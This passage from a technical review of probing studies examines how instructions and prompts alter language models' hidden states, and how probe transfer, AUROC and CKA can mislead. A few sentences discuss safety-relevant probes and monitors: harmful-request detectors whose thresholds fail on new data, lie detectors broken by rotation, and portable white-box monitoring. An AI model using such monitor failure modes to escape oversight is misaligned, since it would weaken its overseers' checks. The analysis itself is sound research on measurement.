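They wrote 26 templates. Five contained a question about toxicity ("Is this a toxic comment?"), five a question about sentiment, five a question about topic, and five a natural language inference problem. Another five put random words before the text, and the last was the text alone. They applied all 26 to eight datasets: one of toxic comments, one of film reviews, four of news articles and two of inference problems. The models were GPT-2 and two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa.

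For most tests, they averaged the hidden states of all the tokens, including those in the prompt, and trained a logistic regression on the averages. The table shows some of their results for the last layer. The figures for toxic comments are F1 scores, which combine the share of toxic comments that the probe flags with the share of flagged comments that are toxic. The other figures are percentages of correct answers.

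| Dataset and model | Text alone | Random words | Toxicity prompts | Sentiment prompts | Topic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, BERT | 60.65 | 61.11 | 61.55 | 61.57 | 61.09 |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | 61.17 | 61.87 | 61.68 | 61.24 | 61.50 |
| Toxic comments, GPT-2 | 60.25 | 59.28 | 59.63 | 59.64 | 59.84 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 86.90 | 87.07 | 87.05 | 87.28 | 86.95 |
| Film reviews, RoBERTa | 90.73 | 90.51 | 90.17 | 90.48 | 90.53 |
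| AG News (topics), BERT | 90.37 | 90.36 | 90.46 | 90.43 | 90.38 |

Relevant prompts did not reliably help. For toxic comments, a sentiment prompt worked best in BERT, random words in RoBERTa and no prompt in GPT-2. For film reviews, sentiment prompts worked best in BERT, but the text alone worked best in RoBERTa. On Swahili news articles, putting random English words before the text raised BERT's F1 score from 67.59 to 68.64, while topic prompts raised it to 68.62.

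The differences are also small: the best and worst figures in every row are less than one point apart. Many are statistically significant, but the toxicity test set has about 64,000 comments, so even a tiny difference can be significant. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy also measured how well natural clusters in the hidden states match the labels, and relevance made no consistent difference there either.

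The two inference datasets add little evidence about whether a prompt helps, because BERT's probes were close to guessing on both. The probes scored between 47% and 52% under every template on the dataset with two possible answers, and their F1 scores were around 33 on the one with three.

Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy warn that their results may not apply to larger, instruction-tuned models, which are further trained on examples of requests and good responses. Their own models have at most a few hundred million parameters, were trained on far less text than current models, and were not instruction-tuned. This limit may be important because Luo and Chatziafratis found that changing the question altered the attention patterns of instruction-tuned models much more than those of the same models before instruction tuning. Chi and colleagues, who used a chat model, found that removing the instruction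 lowered agreement by 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect, a far larger effect than any in the table above. But they also probed the last token and removed an instruction that came after the text, so instruction tuning may not be the main reason for the difference.

### Deleting a prompt or leaving its tokens out of the average

When Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy averaged over all tokens, the prompt could affect the result both by changing the text's hidden states through attention and by adding its own hidden states to the average. To separate these effects, they kept the prompt in BERT's input but left its tokens out of the average. The figures below are for toxic comments in the last layer.

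| Prompt | In the input and the average | In the input only | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity prompts | 61.55 | 61.17 | 60.65 |
| Random words | 61.11 | 60.95 | 60.65 |

Leaving the toxicity prompts out of the average lowered the score by 0.38, and deleting them lowered it by 0.90. The first change tests whether the probe relied on the prompts' own hidden states. Deletion also removes the prompts' influence on every other token, which accounts for the remaining 0.52. Random words produced 0.30 of this 0.52, so much of it did not come from the prompts' meaning.

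When Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy left the prompt out of the average, scores changed by at most 0.41 points on the three datasets where they tried this. They conclude that the text's own tokens are enough to build a good representation once the prompt has influenced them. However, their average still included a special token that BERT places at the start of every input. That token can attend to the prompt, so the separation was incomplete. Marking the boundary between prompt and text with BERT's separator token made little difference.

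A further test removed the influence through attention and kept only the averaging. They ran the text through BERT on its own to get a vector t, ran the instruction on its own to get a vector c, and averaged the two. On toxic comments, the probe's score was then between 60.47 and 60.49 for every type of prompt in the last layer, and between 60.10 and 60.13 in the second-to-last. The reason is clear from the probe's formula:

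w·(t + c)/2 + b = (w/2)·t + (b + w·c/2)

The vector c is the same for every text, so the final bracket is a constant, and training can offset it with a different b. A fixed instruction can therefore help a retrained linear probe only if it changes the hidden states of different texts in different ways, which requires attention between the instruction and the text. If the researcher instead trains a probe on t alone and tests it on vectors that include c, the constant shifts every prediction and may push many across the probe's threshold.

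An ordinary average over all tokens is not quite so harmless, even in a causal model. If the prompt comes first, its tokens cannot attend to the text, so their hidden states are the same for every text. With n_P prompt tokens averaging c and n_T text tokens averaging t, the overall average is

(n_P·c + n_T·t) / (n_P + n_T)

The weight on c now depends on the text's length. A 20-token instruction makes up 29% of the average for a 50-token comment and 4% for a 480-token essay. A probe can use this to estimate the text's length, as it can with the extreme values at the first token. Leaving the prompt's tokens out of the average prevents this, so it is the better default when the question is about the text.

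BERT's prompt tokens can attend to the text, so their hidden states may contain information about it. The probe's 0.38 drop in the toxicity test could be partly due to losing information about the comment that BERT had stored at the prompt's positions. A drop after excluding these tokens therefore doesn't prove that the probe had been recognising the prompt.

Some systems that turn texts into vectors for search exclude the instruction from the vector without deleting it from the input. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *NV-Embed*, leave the instruction's tokens out of the final vector but note that they still affect the result through attention. This suits a search system, whose vectors are supposed to depend on the task. A researcher who uses the same method measures a representation of the text that the instruction has influenced, and still needs to run the model with the instruction deleted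 to find out what it computes without it.

Averaging a text's hidden states equally can also dilute information that they contain. Luo and Chatziafratis computed text vectors with embedding models that never received the question, then gave more weight to the words that a separate language model attended to when given the question. This reweighting raised a probe's accuracy by 3 to 11 points when the label was the type of one marked name in a sentence of about 30 words. When the label was the country where a long news article was set, probes already reached 94 to 96% accuracy with the equal average, and reweighting changed this by less than a point.

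## Choosing how to measure the change

Suppose a probe predicts essay grades well when the input includes the instruction "Score this essay", and a researcher then deletes that instruction. There are several ways to ask whether the essay's representation has changed, and each needs its own measurement.

| Question | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Can a probe still recover the grade? | Train and test a new probe without the instruction |
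| Is the information about the grade in the same place? | Test the old probe, unchanged, without the instruction |
| Has the overall arrangement of the hidden states changed? | Compare the two sets of hidden states with a similarity measure |
| Do the hidden states carry information about the instruction? | Train a probe to predict whether the instruction was present |

Researchers can measure the change with a retrained probe, which they train and test under the same prompt condition, or a transferred probe, which they train under one condition and test under another without changing its weights or threshold. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same hidden states.

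### Shift, rotation and loss

A hypothetical probe scores equal numbers of weak and strong essays, giving every weak essay −1 and every strong essay +1. Its threshold is 0, so it classifies them all correctly. Adding an instruction then raises every score by 3, to 2 for weak essays and 4 for strong ones. The transferred probe still has its threshold at 0, so it calls every essay strong and its accuracy falls to 50%. A retrained probe moves the threshold to 3 and classifies every essay correctly.

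The instruction didn't change the order of the essays, so the transferred probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is still 1.0. AUROC is the probability that a random strong essay scores above a random weak one, with ties counted as half. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, never changes it.

This holds only if the researcher calculates AUROC separately for each prompt condition. Pooling essays with and without the instruction would compare a strong essay at 1 with a weak essay at 2, lowering AUROC to 0.75 even though the ranking is perfect within each condition.

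A rotation, by contrast, can make the old probe fail even when a retrained probe would work. Suppose the hidden states have two coordinates, with weak essays at (−1, 0) and strong essays at (1, 0). A probe with weights (1, 0) uses only the first coordinate. If an instruction rotates these points by 90 degrees, weak essays move to (0, −1) and strong essays to (0, 1). The old probe now scores every essay 0, while a retrained probe with weights (0, 1) separates them perfectly. A rotation of more than 90 degrees would push the old probe's AUROC below 0.5, as von Klinski and colleagues found in some lie detectors.

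In a real loss, the instruction moves both classes to the same point, and no probe can separate them.

| Effect of the instruction | Transferred probe, accuracy | Transferred probe, AUROC | Retrained probe, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 50% | 1.0 | 100% |
| 90-degree rotation | 50% | 0.5 | 100% |
| Loss | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |

The transferred probe's accuracy is the same in all three cases, so it can't distinguish them. The retrained probe's accuracy doesn't show the shift or the rotation. The probe compensates for a shift by adjusting its constant, as in Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy's experiment with a fixed instruction vector. A study therefore needs at least the transferred probe's AUROC and the retrained probe's accuracy.

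### Transferred probes on real data

Real classes overlap, so a small rotation does only a little damage. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread, then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Here d is the distance between the class averages in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If the classes are also equally spread in every direction, a rotation by angle θ multiplies d by cos θ. When d is 2 before rotation, AUROC is 0.92 with no rotation, 0.89 after 30 degrees, 0.76 after 60 and 0.5 after 90.

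*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested this rule across models instead of prompts. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to a chat model and a reasoning model derived from each. The direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the class separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the cosine rule predicts, probably because part of the turn was in directions that the probes ignore. It is therefore better to test the old probe than to rely on the angle between the two directions.

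The thresholds transferred much less well to new data. Tsatsos set each base model's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe requests in one dataset, but the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic requests in another.

A threshold can also stop working when the prompt changes. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) shows this for a threshold on a model's answer probabilities, not on a probe. The threshold determined which questions the model should answer and was meant to keep the risk of error below 10%. When the researchers switched to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the risk rose to 20.3%. A new threshold lowered it to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36.0% of the questions, down from 67.4% with the old one.

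When classes are unbalanced, accuracy can make a useful probe look worthless even after the threshold is refitted. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tested a transferred probe that predicted whether a model had seen enough of a video to answer a question. The probe's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.76 on datasets where only 13% to 29% of cases were "ready". But even with the best possible threshold, its accuracy was less than 3 percentage points higher than that of always predicting "not ready".

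*Intention Collapse* (2026) provides evidence that changing the prompt damages the ranking itself. It trained probes under one style of prompting and tested them under another, and AUROC fell systematically. A constant shift cannot lower AUROC, so the prompts must have changed something more. But some of these probes were weak to begin with. For Mistral-7B under a step-by-step prompt, AUROC was 0.56 and 0.52 on the two benchmarks, and both confidence intervals included 0.5.

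#### Grades instead of classes

Essay grades have more than two values, and correlation then plays the part of AUROC, because it ignores constant shifts and positive rescaling. Quadratic weighted kappa, the measure that Chi and colleagues used, does not ignore them. If a probe was perfect and a new prompt raises all its predictions by c, the kappa becomes

2s² / (2s² + c²)

where s is the standard deviation of the grades. With s = 1 and c = 1, kappa falls from 1 to 0.67 while the correlation stays at 1. A researcher who reports only kappa for a transferred probe could mistake this shift for lost information.

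Rescaling can have a much larger effect. Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes to predict the positions of objects in pictures drawn in one visual style, then tested them on another style. They first subtracted each style's average to remove any shift. The correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.65, but R² (1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average) fell to −58.8. After they rescaled the predictions using half of the new pictures, R² was 0.16 when transferring one way between the styles and 0.31 the other way. Most of the drop in R² came from scale, although the lower correlation shows that the directions had changed too.

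#### Telling a rotation from a loss

If a probe fails when transferred but succeeds when retrained, the information is still present but represented differently. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tested how well probes transfer between models. They described each hidden state by its angles to a fixed set of example inputs, so that one probe could work on models of different sizes. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, probes for the correct answer had an average AUROC of 0.891 on the model they were trained on and 0.725 on other models. On a set of science questions, the figures were 0.994 and 0.992. How well a probe transfers can therefore depend heavily on the dataset, even with the same models and method.

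A retrained probe's success isn't conclusive, though, because the probe may be using different information. Without the instruction, for instance, it might predict the grade from the essay's length. A stricter test is to undo the rotation and keep the old probe. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) does this between models, using 600 unlabelled sentences to find the rotation that best maps one model's hidden states onto another's. On its main tasks, the old probes achieved 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance AUROC of probes trained on the new model.

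The same method should work between prompts. The researcher would run unlabelled essays through the model with and without the instruction, fit a rotation between the two sets of hidden states, and apply it before using the old probe. The fit doesn't use grades, so it cannot introduce a new way of predicting them.

All these comparisons need the same split of essays into training and test sets in every condition. If an essay is in the training set with the instruction and in the test set without it, the probe may rely on features specific to that essay, which would make transfer look better than it is.

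### Detecting the prompt

A probe can predict whether the instruction was present even when the information about quality is intact, so its accuracy doesn't show whether that information was lost. In the shift example, scores were −1 and 1 without the instruction and 2 and 4 with it. A threshold of 1.5 identifies the condition every time, but the information about quality is intact because the two scores differ by 2 in both conditions.

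The rotation example gives the opposite result. The essays sit at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) without the instruction and at (0, −1) and (0, 1) with it. Both sets have the same centre, so no straight line separates them. A linear probe therefore can't reliably detect the instruction, even though the old quality probe no longer works at all once the instruction is added. How easily a probe detects the prompt is thus little guide to how the prompt changed the rest of the representation.

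### Comparing the whole arrangement with CKA

Probes test one label at a time. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* for comparing networks, needs no labels. Put the essays' hidden states with the instruction in a matrix X and those without it in a matrix Y, with one row per essay and one column per coordinate. Subtract each column's average. Then

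CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The formula is equivalent to computing the dot product between every pair of essays in each condition, then taking the cosine similarity between the two lists of dot products. A value of 1 means the essays are arranged the same way relative to one another in both conditions, apart from overall scale.

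CKA can't detect a constant shift, a rotation or a uniform rescaling of all the hidden states. Subtracting the averages removes the shift, rotation leaves every dot product the same, and the denominator cancels the rescaling. In the examples above, CKA is exactly 1 for both the shift and the 90-degree rotation, although the old probe's accuracy is only 50% after either.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted the measure to ignore rotations because two separately trained networks need not use matching coordinates. A single model uses the same coordinates with and without the instruction, and its later layers apply the same fixed weights in both cases, so a rotation can change what those layers compute.

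CKA can also miss a loss of information, because it gives most weight to the directions in which hidden states vary most. Suppose hidden states have two independent coordinates, one for topic with a standard deviation of 10 and one for quality with a standard deviation of 1. If deleting the instruction sets the quality coordinate to 0 for every essay, no probe can recover quality, but the CKA between the hidden states with and without the instruction is 0.99995.

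Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) found something similar in BERT in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They removed components of the last layer's hidden states, starting with those that varied least, and counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the normal difference between copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. CKA did not detect the change until they had removed 97% of the components. By then, a probe's accuracy at classifying sentiment had dropped from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%).

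CKA can also fall sharply even though the old probe still works. For example, if 50 independent coordinates have equal spread and an instruction multiplies the quality coordinate by 10, CKA falls to 0.21. The old probe still classifies every essay as before, because its scores have only moved further from 0. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that moving one group of points can sharply lower CKA while the same linear classifier still separates the groups by the same margin. Moving a single point far enough has a similar effect, so an unusual text or a token with extreme values could dominate the result.

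#### The number of rows

Ordinary CKA is too high when there are few rows and many coordinates. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for unrelated random data. When both matrices have n rows and p columns, it simplifies to

p / (p + n + 1)

With 200 texts and 4,096 coordinates, two unrelated random matrices would score about 0.95. According to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), at least one method for tracing a language model's origin uses only 200 samples.

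A corrected formula, debiased CKA, removes most of this error. Another option is to shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that each text in X is paired with a random text in Y, and recompute CKA many times. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) uses 1,000 shuffles to find the values that chance would produce. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that correcting CKA by shuffling gave nearly the same results as debiased CKA.

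### System prompts in 17 models

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) combined CKA with a probe for the prompt. They gave 17 instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 100 queries without a system prompt and with each of 20 system prompts. At every layer, they calculated CKA between the hidden states with and without the system prompt and averaged it over the queries. Their main measure is the share of layers where this average fell below 0.95. The table shows the results for the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

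| Type of system prompt | Example | Layers below 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a Shakespearean actor. Respond in iambic pentameter." | 50.3% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |

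The same contrast between persona and safety prompts appeared in the two largest models, with 81.5% for persona prompts and 9.1% for safety prompts in LLaMA-3.1-70B, and 33.0% and 5.1% in Qwen-2.5-72B. Prompt length doesn't explain the contrast, because the safety prompts were slightly longer on average (15.0 tokens, against 13.8 for personas).

The 0.95 threshold lies about 16 standard deviations below the values Usama and Chang got by comparing hidden states under identical prompts, which averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. They give the distance as about 300 standard deviations, but even 16 is far too large for noise. However, the share of layers counted as affected depends heavily on the threshold. In OLMo-2-7B, it was 54.5% with a threshold of 0.90 and 81.8% with 0.99. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so it is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

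Their use of CKA also differs from the essay example above. Each row is a token, and they calculate CKA within each query before averaging over queries. They use the ordinary formula, which is biased upward when a query has few tokens relative to the number of coordinates. With 20 tokens and 4,096 coordinates, unrelated random data would score 0.995. Real hidden states vary mainly along fewer directions, which lowers this baseline, and their layer averages went as low as 0.88. The bias can't explain why persona and safety prompts differ within a model, since the queries and the number of coordinates are the same for both, but it could distort comparisons between models of different widths.

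A more basic problem is that CKA computed within a query cannot detect a shift that is the same for every token in that query, even if the shift differs between queries. Suppose weak essays score −1 and strong essays +1, and a system prompt adds 3 to every token of a weak essay and 1 to every token of a strong one. All the essays now score 2, so the information about quality is gone, but CKA within each essay is still 1.

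#### Reading the category of the prompt

Usama and Chang also trained a classifier at each layer to predict which of five categories a system prompt belonged to. In the 14 smaller models, accuracy averaged 97.8% and was above 85% at every layer, compared with 21% by chance. They conclude that models encode safety prompts at every layer, but that these prompts barely affect the models' behavior.

The reported accuracy is probably too high. Usama and Chang combined 100 queries with 19 prompts and divided the examples into five folds, training on four and testing on the fifth. They do not mention keeping all examples of one prompt in the same fold. If they divided the examples at random, every prompt appeared in both training and test data. The classifier could then have learned to recognise the 19 individual prompts without learning what personas or safety instructions have in common. A better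 test would train on three prompts from each category and test on the fourth. Noël found that different wordings of "this is a test" produced quite different directions, which suggests that accuracy would be lower on unseen prompts.

Usama and Chang also gave the classifier an unusually easy input, the hidden state with the system prompt minus the hidden state for the same query without it. This subtraction removes much of the variation between queries and leaves mainly the effect of the prompt. The 97.8% result therefore doesn't show how well a probe could identify the category from an ordinary hidden state, without a matching prompt-free run to subtract.

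Even a perfectly readable category would not show that the model barely acts on safety prompts. A prompt that adds one constant vector to every token would be easy to detect and would leave CKA at 1, but later layers could still respond strongly to that vector. Usama and Chang's other similarity measures do not rule this out. Procrustes distance agreed closely with CKA (correlation 0.99), but it also ignores rotations and, in its standard form, constant shifts. Plain cosine similarity, which both can change, was almost unrelated to CKA (correlation 0.03).

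#### The patching test

To test whether the layers with low CKA affect what a model writes, Usama and Chang used activation patching, which overwrites hidden states in one run with those from another. They ran each model with a system prompt on ten coding questions and replaced the hidden states at the five layers with the lowest CKA with those from the run without the prompt. They then did the same for the five layers with the highest CKA. In each case, they measured the share of output lines that looked like code.

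In 16 of the 17 models, patching the low-CKA layers changed the share of lines that look like code by at least 0.01 more than patching the high-CKA layers did. That margin is small for ten questions, but in the three largest models, patching the low-CKA layers changed the share by more than 0.42, while patching the high-CKA layers changed it by less than 0.03. Patching also removes shifts and rotations, which CKA does not detect, so the small effect at the high-CKA layers is evidence that no undetected shift there controlled the amount of code. It is not evidence about safety prompts, because the share of lines that look like code does not measure whether a model is being cautious.

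## Results when the probe reads the text's own tokens

Waldis and colleagues probed the text tokens and the answer tokens separately to find out whether an instruction changes a model's representation of a text or only its answer. They conclude that instructions shape how a model produces its answer but leave its processing of the text mostly unchanged. Their evidence, from more than half a million probing runs, supports a narrower version of this conclusion.

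### Five judgments under three prompts

Waldis and colleagues turned five existing datasets into yes/no judgments, with 5,000 items for each. A "yes" item often differs from a "no" item by only a word or two.

| Dataset | What the instruction asks | Example, with both versions |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Is the text grammatical? | "The patients/patient care for Adam." |
| StereoSet | Does it contain a stereotype? | "The strong/weak mover carried the couch to the truck." |
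| oLMpics | Does it make sense? | "It was not/really manly, it was really unmanly." |
| EWOK | Is it plausible? | "Ali is 35 years older than Wei. Ali is Wei's parent/child." |
| ToM (theory of mind) | Is the last sentence correct, given the story? | After someone moves a banana to a green basket: "The banana is in the green basket/red cupboard." |

The main models were Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each judged the items under three prompts: the instruction before the text, the text before the instruction, and four solved examples with no instruction. The text tokens can't attend to an instruction placed after them, so they could draw on an instruction in the first prompt, nothing in the second, and four examples in the third.

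At every layer, Waldis and colleagues averaged the hidden states of the text tokens and trained a linear probe to predict the correct judgment. They did the same for the answer tokens.

| | Text tokens | Answer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in probe accuracy across the prompts | ±0.7 points | ±2.2 points |
| Correlation between probe accuracy and the model's own accuracy | −0.15 | 0.62 |
| Layer where probe accuracy peaked | about 15 | about 17 |

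The probes recovered the judgment from the text tokens almost equally well with or without a request for it in the prompt. The models' own accuracy also varied little, from about 63% with the text first to 66% with the instruction first. Individual answers changed more. The answers from the two prompts with an instruction matched on 77% of items, but each set matched the answers from the four-example prompt on only about 60%, and all three matched on 48%. The text-token probes gave more consistent predictions across the prompts than the answer-token probes.

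The correlations are Kendall's τ, which compares rankings, here of combinations of model, task and prompt. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.62 means that in 81% of pairs of combinations, the one with the better probe also has the better answers. A τ of −0.15 means that this is true of about 42% of pairs.

The correlation of −0.15 between probe accuracy at the text tokens and the models' answer accuracy must come mostly from differences between tasks and models, because this probe accuracy hardly changed between prompts. The tasks where the text-token probe did well were not the ones where the models answered well, but the models may still have used the information in the text tokens when they answered.

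Part of the correlation at the answer tokens probably arises because the probe can read the model's answer from the token itself. Once a model has written "yes", that word becomes the input at the answer position, and the hidden state there starts out as the vector for "yes". A probe could identify the word and output the same answer, which would make it right exactly as often as the model. Consistent with this, the answer-token probes matched the models' answers best in the early layers, where a hidden state is still close to the vector for its word. A probe at the last input token, before the model has written anything, could not read the answer this way.

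Waldis and colleagues also report on their project page that a probe's prediction for an item aligned with the model's answer up to 35% of the time at the text tokens and up to 60% at the answer tokens. These figures are hard to interpret because two unrelated yes/no predictions would usually match about half the time.

### Cutting attention to the instruction

To test cause and effect, Waldis and colleagues put the instruction first and blocked attention to it. Blocking attention from all later tokens lowered the models' accuracy by 58.0 points, but lowered probe accuracy by only 0.8 points at the text tokens and 3.0 at the answer tokens. Blocking attention from the text tokens alone lowered the models' accuracy by 4.0 points and probe accuracy at the text tokens by 0.8 again.

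The two 0.8s must match because both cuts stop the text tokens from attending to the instruction and differ only in what later tokens can attend to. The text tokens therefore have the same hidden states under both cuts, unless a label such as "Text:" relays some of the instruction. Their match is a useful check on the code but not a second piece of evidence. The text-first prompt also produces nearly the same hidden states, apart from the text's position, so the ±0.7 in the table partly repeats the same comparison.

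The 58-point fall, from about 66% with the instruction first to about 8% after the cut, is mostly due to the format of the answers. If the two labels are about equally common, a model that always wrote "yes" would score about 50%. To score 8% with yes/no answers, a model would have to work out the right answer and then give the other one. It is much more likely that the models stopped answering "yes" or "no", since they could no longer attend to the words that told them to, and the exact-match scoring counted every other reply as wrong. If their remaining yes/no answers were right half the time, they gave one on only about 16% of the items.

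Comparing the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" would have removed most of the problem, because this works even when the model's top choice is another word.

At the answer tokens, the probe's score fell by only 3.0 points, although the models were mostly writing something other than "yes" or "no". So the answer word can't have been the probe's only source of information. The small fall also means that the instruction had only a modest effect on the information at the answer tokens, much closer to its effect at the text tokens than the 58 points suggest.

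### Unrelated instructions and swapped answers

Waldis and colleagues also replaced the instruction with an unrelated one, to check whether the text contained the letter "a" a given number of times. The probe's accuracy on the original judgment fell by 10 points at the answer tokens and by 2 at the text tokens.

One would expect a large fall at the answer tokens even if the instruction did not change how the model represented the text. The model's "yes" or "no" was now about a letter count, so the answer word could not give a probe any information about grammar or plausibility.

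The 2-point fall at the text tokens is small, but it is more than twice the 0.8-point fall when the text tokens could not attend to any instruction. The unrelated instruction may have changed how the model processed the text, making the original judgment slightly harder to recover than with no instruction, but a difference of about one point could also be noise.

In another set of tests, the question stayed the same but the required answers changed. The models had to write "no" for a positive judgment and "yes" for a negative one, swap "yes" and "no" on randomly selected items, answer "apple" or "banana", or use a random pair of words. Swapping the labels on every item lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 20.9 points. Probe accuracy at the text tokens barely changed. Waldis and colleagues call the effect at the answer tokens minor in their discussion but substantial in a figure caption.

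Retrained probes will miss some of the effect of a complete swap. Suppose a probe at the answer tokens gives "yes" a positive score and "no" a negative one. If a model follows the swapped instruction perfectly, every score changes sign. Retraining reverses the probe's weights and makes it as accurate as before, while a transferred probe would get every item wrong. The random swap is a better test because the answer word alone no longer reveals the judgment. It would be the most useful of these results, but the reports of the answer-token figures disagree.

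### Differences between tasks

The averages combine tasks on which the instruction had opposite effects. The table gives the correlation with behavior within each task, and the change in the models' accuracy when only the text tokens were blocked from attending to the instruction.

| Task | Correlation, text tokens | Correlation, answer tokens | Change in the model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 0.37 | 0.56 | −13 |
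| Stereotypes (StereoSet) | 0.29 | 0.58 | no figure given |
| Reasoning (oLMpics) | 0.21 | 0.53 | minimal |
| World knowledge (EWOK) | 0.29 | 0.70 | minimal |
| Theory of mind (ToM) | 0.15 | 0.22 | +6 |

The correlation at the text tokens is positive within every task, which supports the view that the overall correlation of −0.15 comes from mixing tasks. The answer tokens have a higher correlation in every task, but the gap is fairly small for grammar and theory of mind.

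The 13-point fall for grammar is the most serious problem for the claim that instructions do not shape processing. This cut stopped only the text tokens from attending to the instruction. The answer tokens still could, so the models still had the question and the required format. Yet they made many more mistakes. Probe accuracy fell by 4 to 7 points at the answer tokens and by at most 2 points at the text tokens, where it fell only in the upper layers.

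One possible explanation is that the instruction changed the text's hidden states in a way that later layers relied on but a retrained probe could not detect. Another is that the text tokens passed the instruction's content to the answer tokens without changing how they represented grammar. A third is that the unusual attention pattern disrupted the models. Cutting some other connection as a control would have tested this, but Waldis and colleagues describe no such control.

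On theory of mind, the models scored 6 points higher when the text tokens could not attend to the instruction. Waldis and colleagues suggest that the instruction interferes with the processing of these stories, which would mean that it does affect processing, but for the worse. The four-example prompt, which had no instruction, also gave the best results on this task, but it lowered accuracy on grammar by about 15 points.

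### Model size and instruction tuning

Waldis and colleagues tested the effect of model size by probing Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion. The table shows how much the information measured by the probes increased from the smallest model to the largest.

| Family | Text tokens | Answer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 30% | 46% |
| OLMo-2 | 20% | 30% |

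They take the larger gains at the answer tokens to mean that larger models improve mainly at expressing what they have already encoded. But the gains at the text tokens are also large, and the gains at the answer tokens may be larger partly because the answer word itself predicts the correct judgment better as models improve.

Probe accuracy also changed differently with depth at the two positions. At the text tokens, Qwen2.5 models of all sizes had similar accuracy in the early layers and then diverged, with larger models reaching higher peaks. At the answer tokens, accuracy stayed nearly flat across layers in models with up to 3 billion parameters but rose much higher in those with 7 billion or more.

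Base and instruction-tuned models had nearly the same probe accuracy at the text tokens, with the tuned models slightly ahead in the upper layers. At the answer tokens, the tuned models did much better, especially on reasoning, world knowledge and theory of mind. This fits the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that training after pretraining mostly changes how a model expresses its knowledge, not the knowledge itself. It also fits a simpler explanation, that base models are worse at following the request for a yes/no answer, so their answer tokens carry less information about the judgment.

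### What retrained probes could not detect

Waldis and colleagues found that their probes did much better on the real labels than on control tasks, that probes with one or two hidden layers gave similar results, and that 100 to 200 examples were enough to show the main patterns. These checks make it unlikely that the information came from the probes rather than the model's representations, but they don't test whether the information stayed in the same place.

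Waldis and colleagues don't describe testing a probe trained with one prompt on texts with a different prompt or none. They retrained the probe for each prompt, so a shift or rotation of the hidden states would not have changed the text-token results. Consistent predictions on individual items don't rule out such a change either, because each prompt had its own probe. An experiment to check for it would train the probe on texts that follow an instruction, then test it unchanged on the same kinds of texts with nothing before them.

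Averaging over the text is another reason for caution. The two versions of "Ali is 35 years older than Wei. Ali is Wei's parent/child" are identical until the last word, so only the hidden states at the end of the text can differ between the plausible and implausible versions. The end gets about a tenth of the weight in the average, and the rest varies between items for reasons unrelated to the label. If the instruction mainly affects how the model processes the last word, averaging will mostly hide the effect. A probe at the last word would be more sensitive.

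Probe results for grammaticality and plausibility are among the least likely to depend on an instruction, because both are properties of the sentence and tracking them helps a model predict text. Results for essay grades may depend more on the instruction, because a grade is based on a much longer text and a marking scheme.

The main models also date from 2024, have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and answered in a single word. Current models often write long reasoning before they answer, so their responses contain many more tokens and the boundary between processing the text and producing an answer is less clear.

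### When the label depends on the question

An instruction matters more when it defines the label. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied questions such as "find the fruit in this list", mainly in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The question determines whether an apple is the item the model should choose, but not whether it is a fruit.

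When the question came after the list, a small set of attention heads encoded the question in their query vectors at the input's last tokens, and those vectors picked out the matching item. Disabling 79 of these heads, under 2% of the model's heads, reduced accuracy from 100% to 22.5%, while disabling 79 random heads left it at 99.6%. When Sen Sharma and colleagues copied the query vectors from a "find the fruit" prompt into a prompt with a different question and list, the model favoured the fruit in the new list 86% of the time.

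When the question came before the list, copying the query vectors had almost no effect. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspected that the model was now judging each item on reading it and storing the result in that item's hidden states. To test this, they took a list, such as one containing an apple, a bus and a violin, and inserted the signal for a match into the hidden states of an item that neither question asked for.

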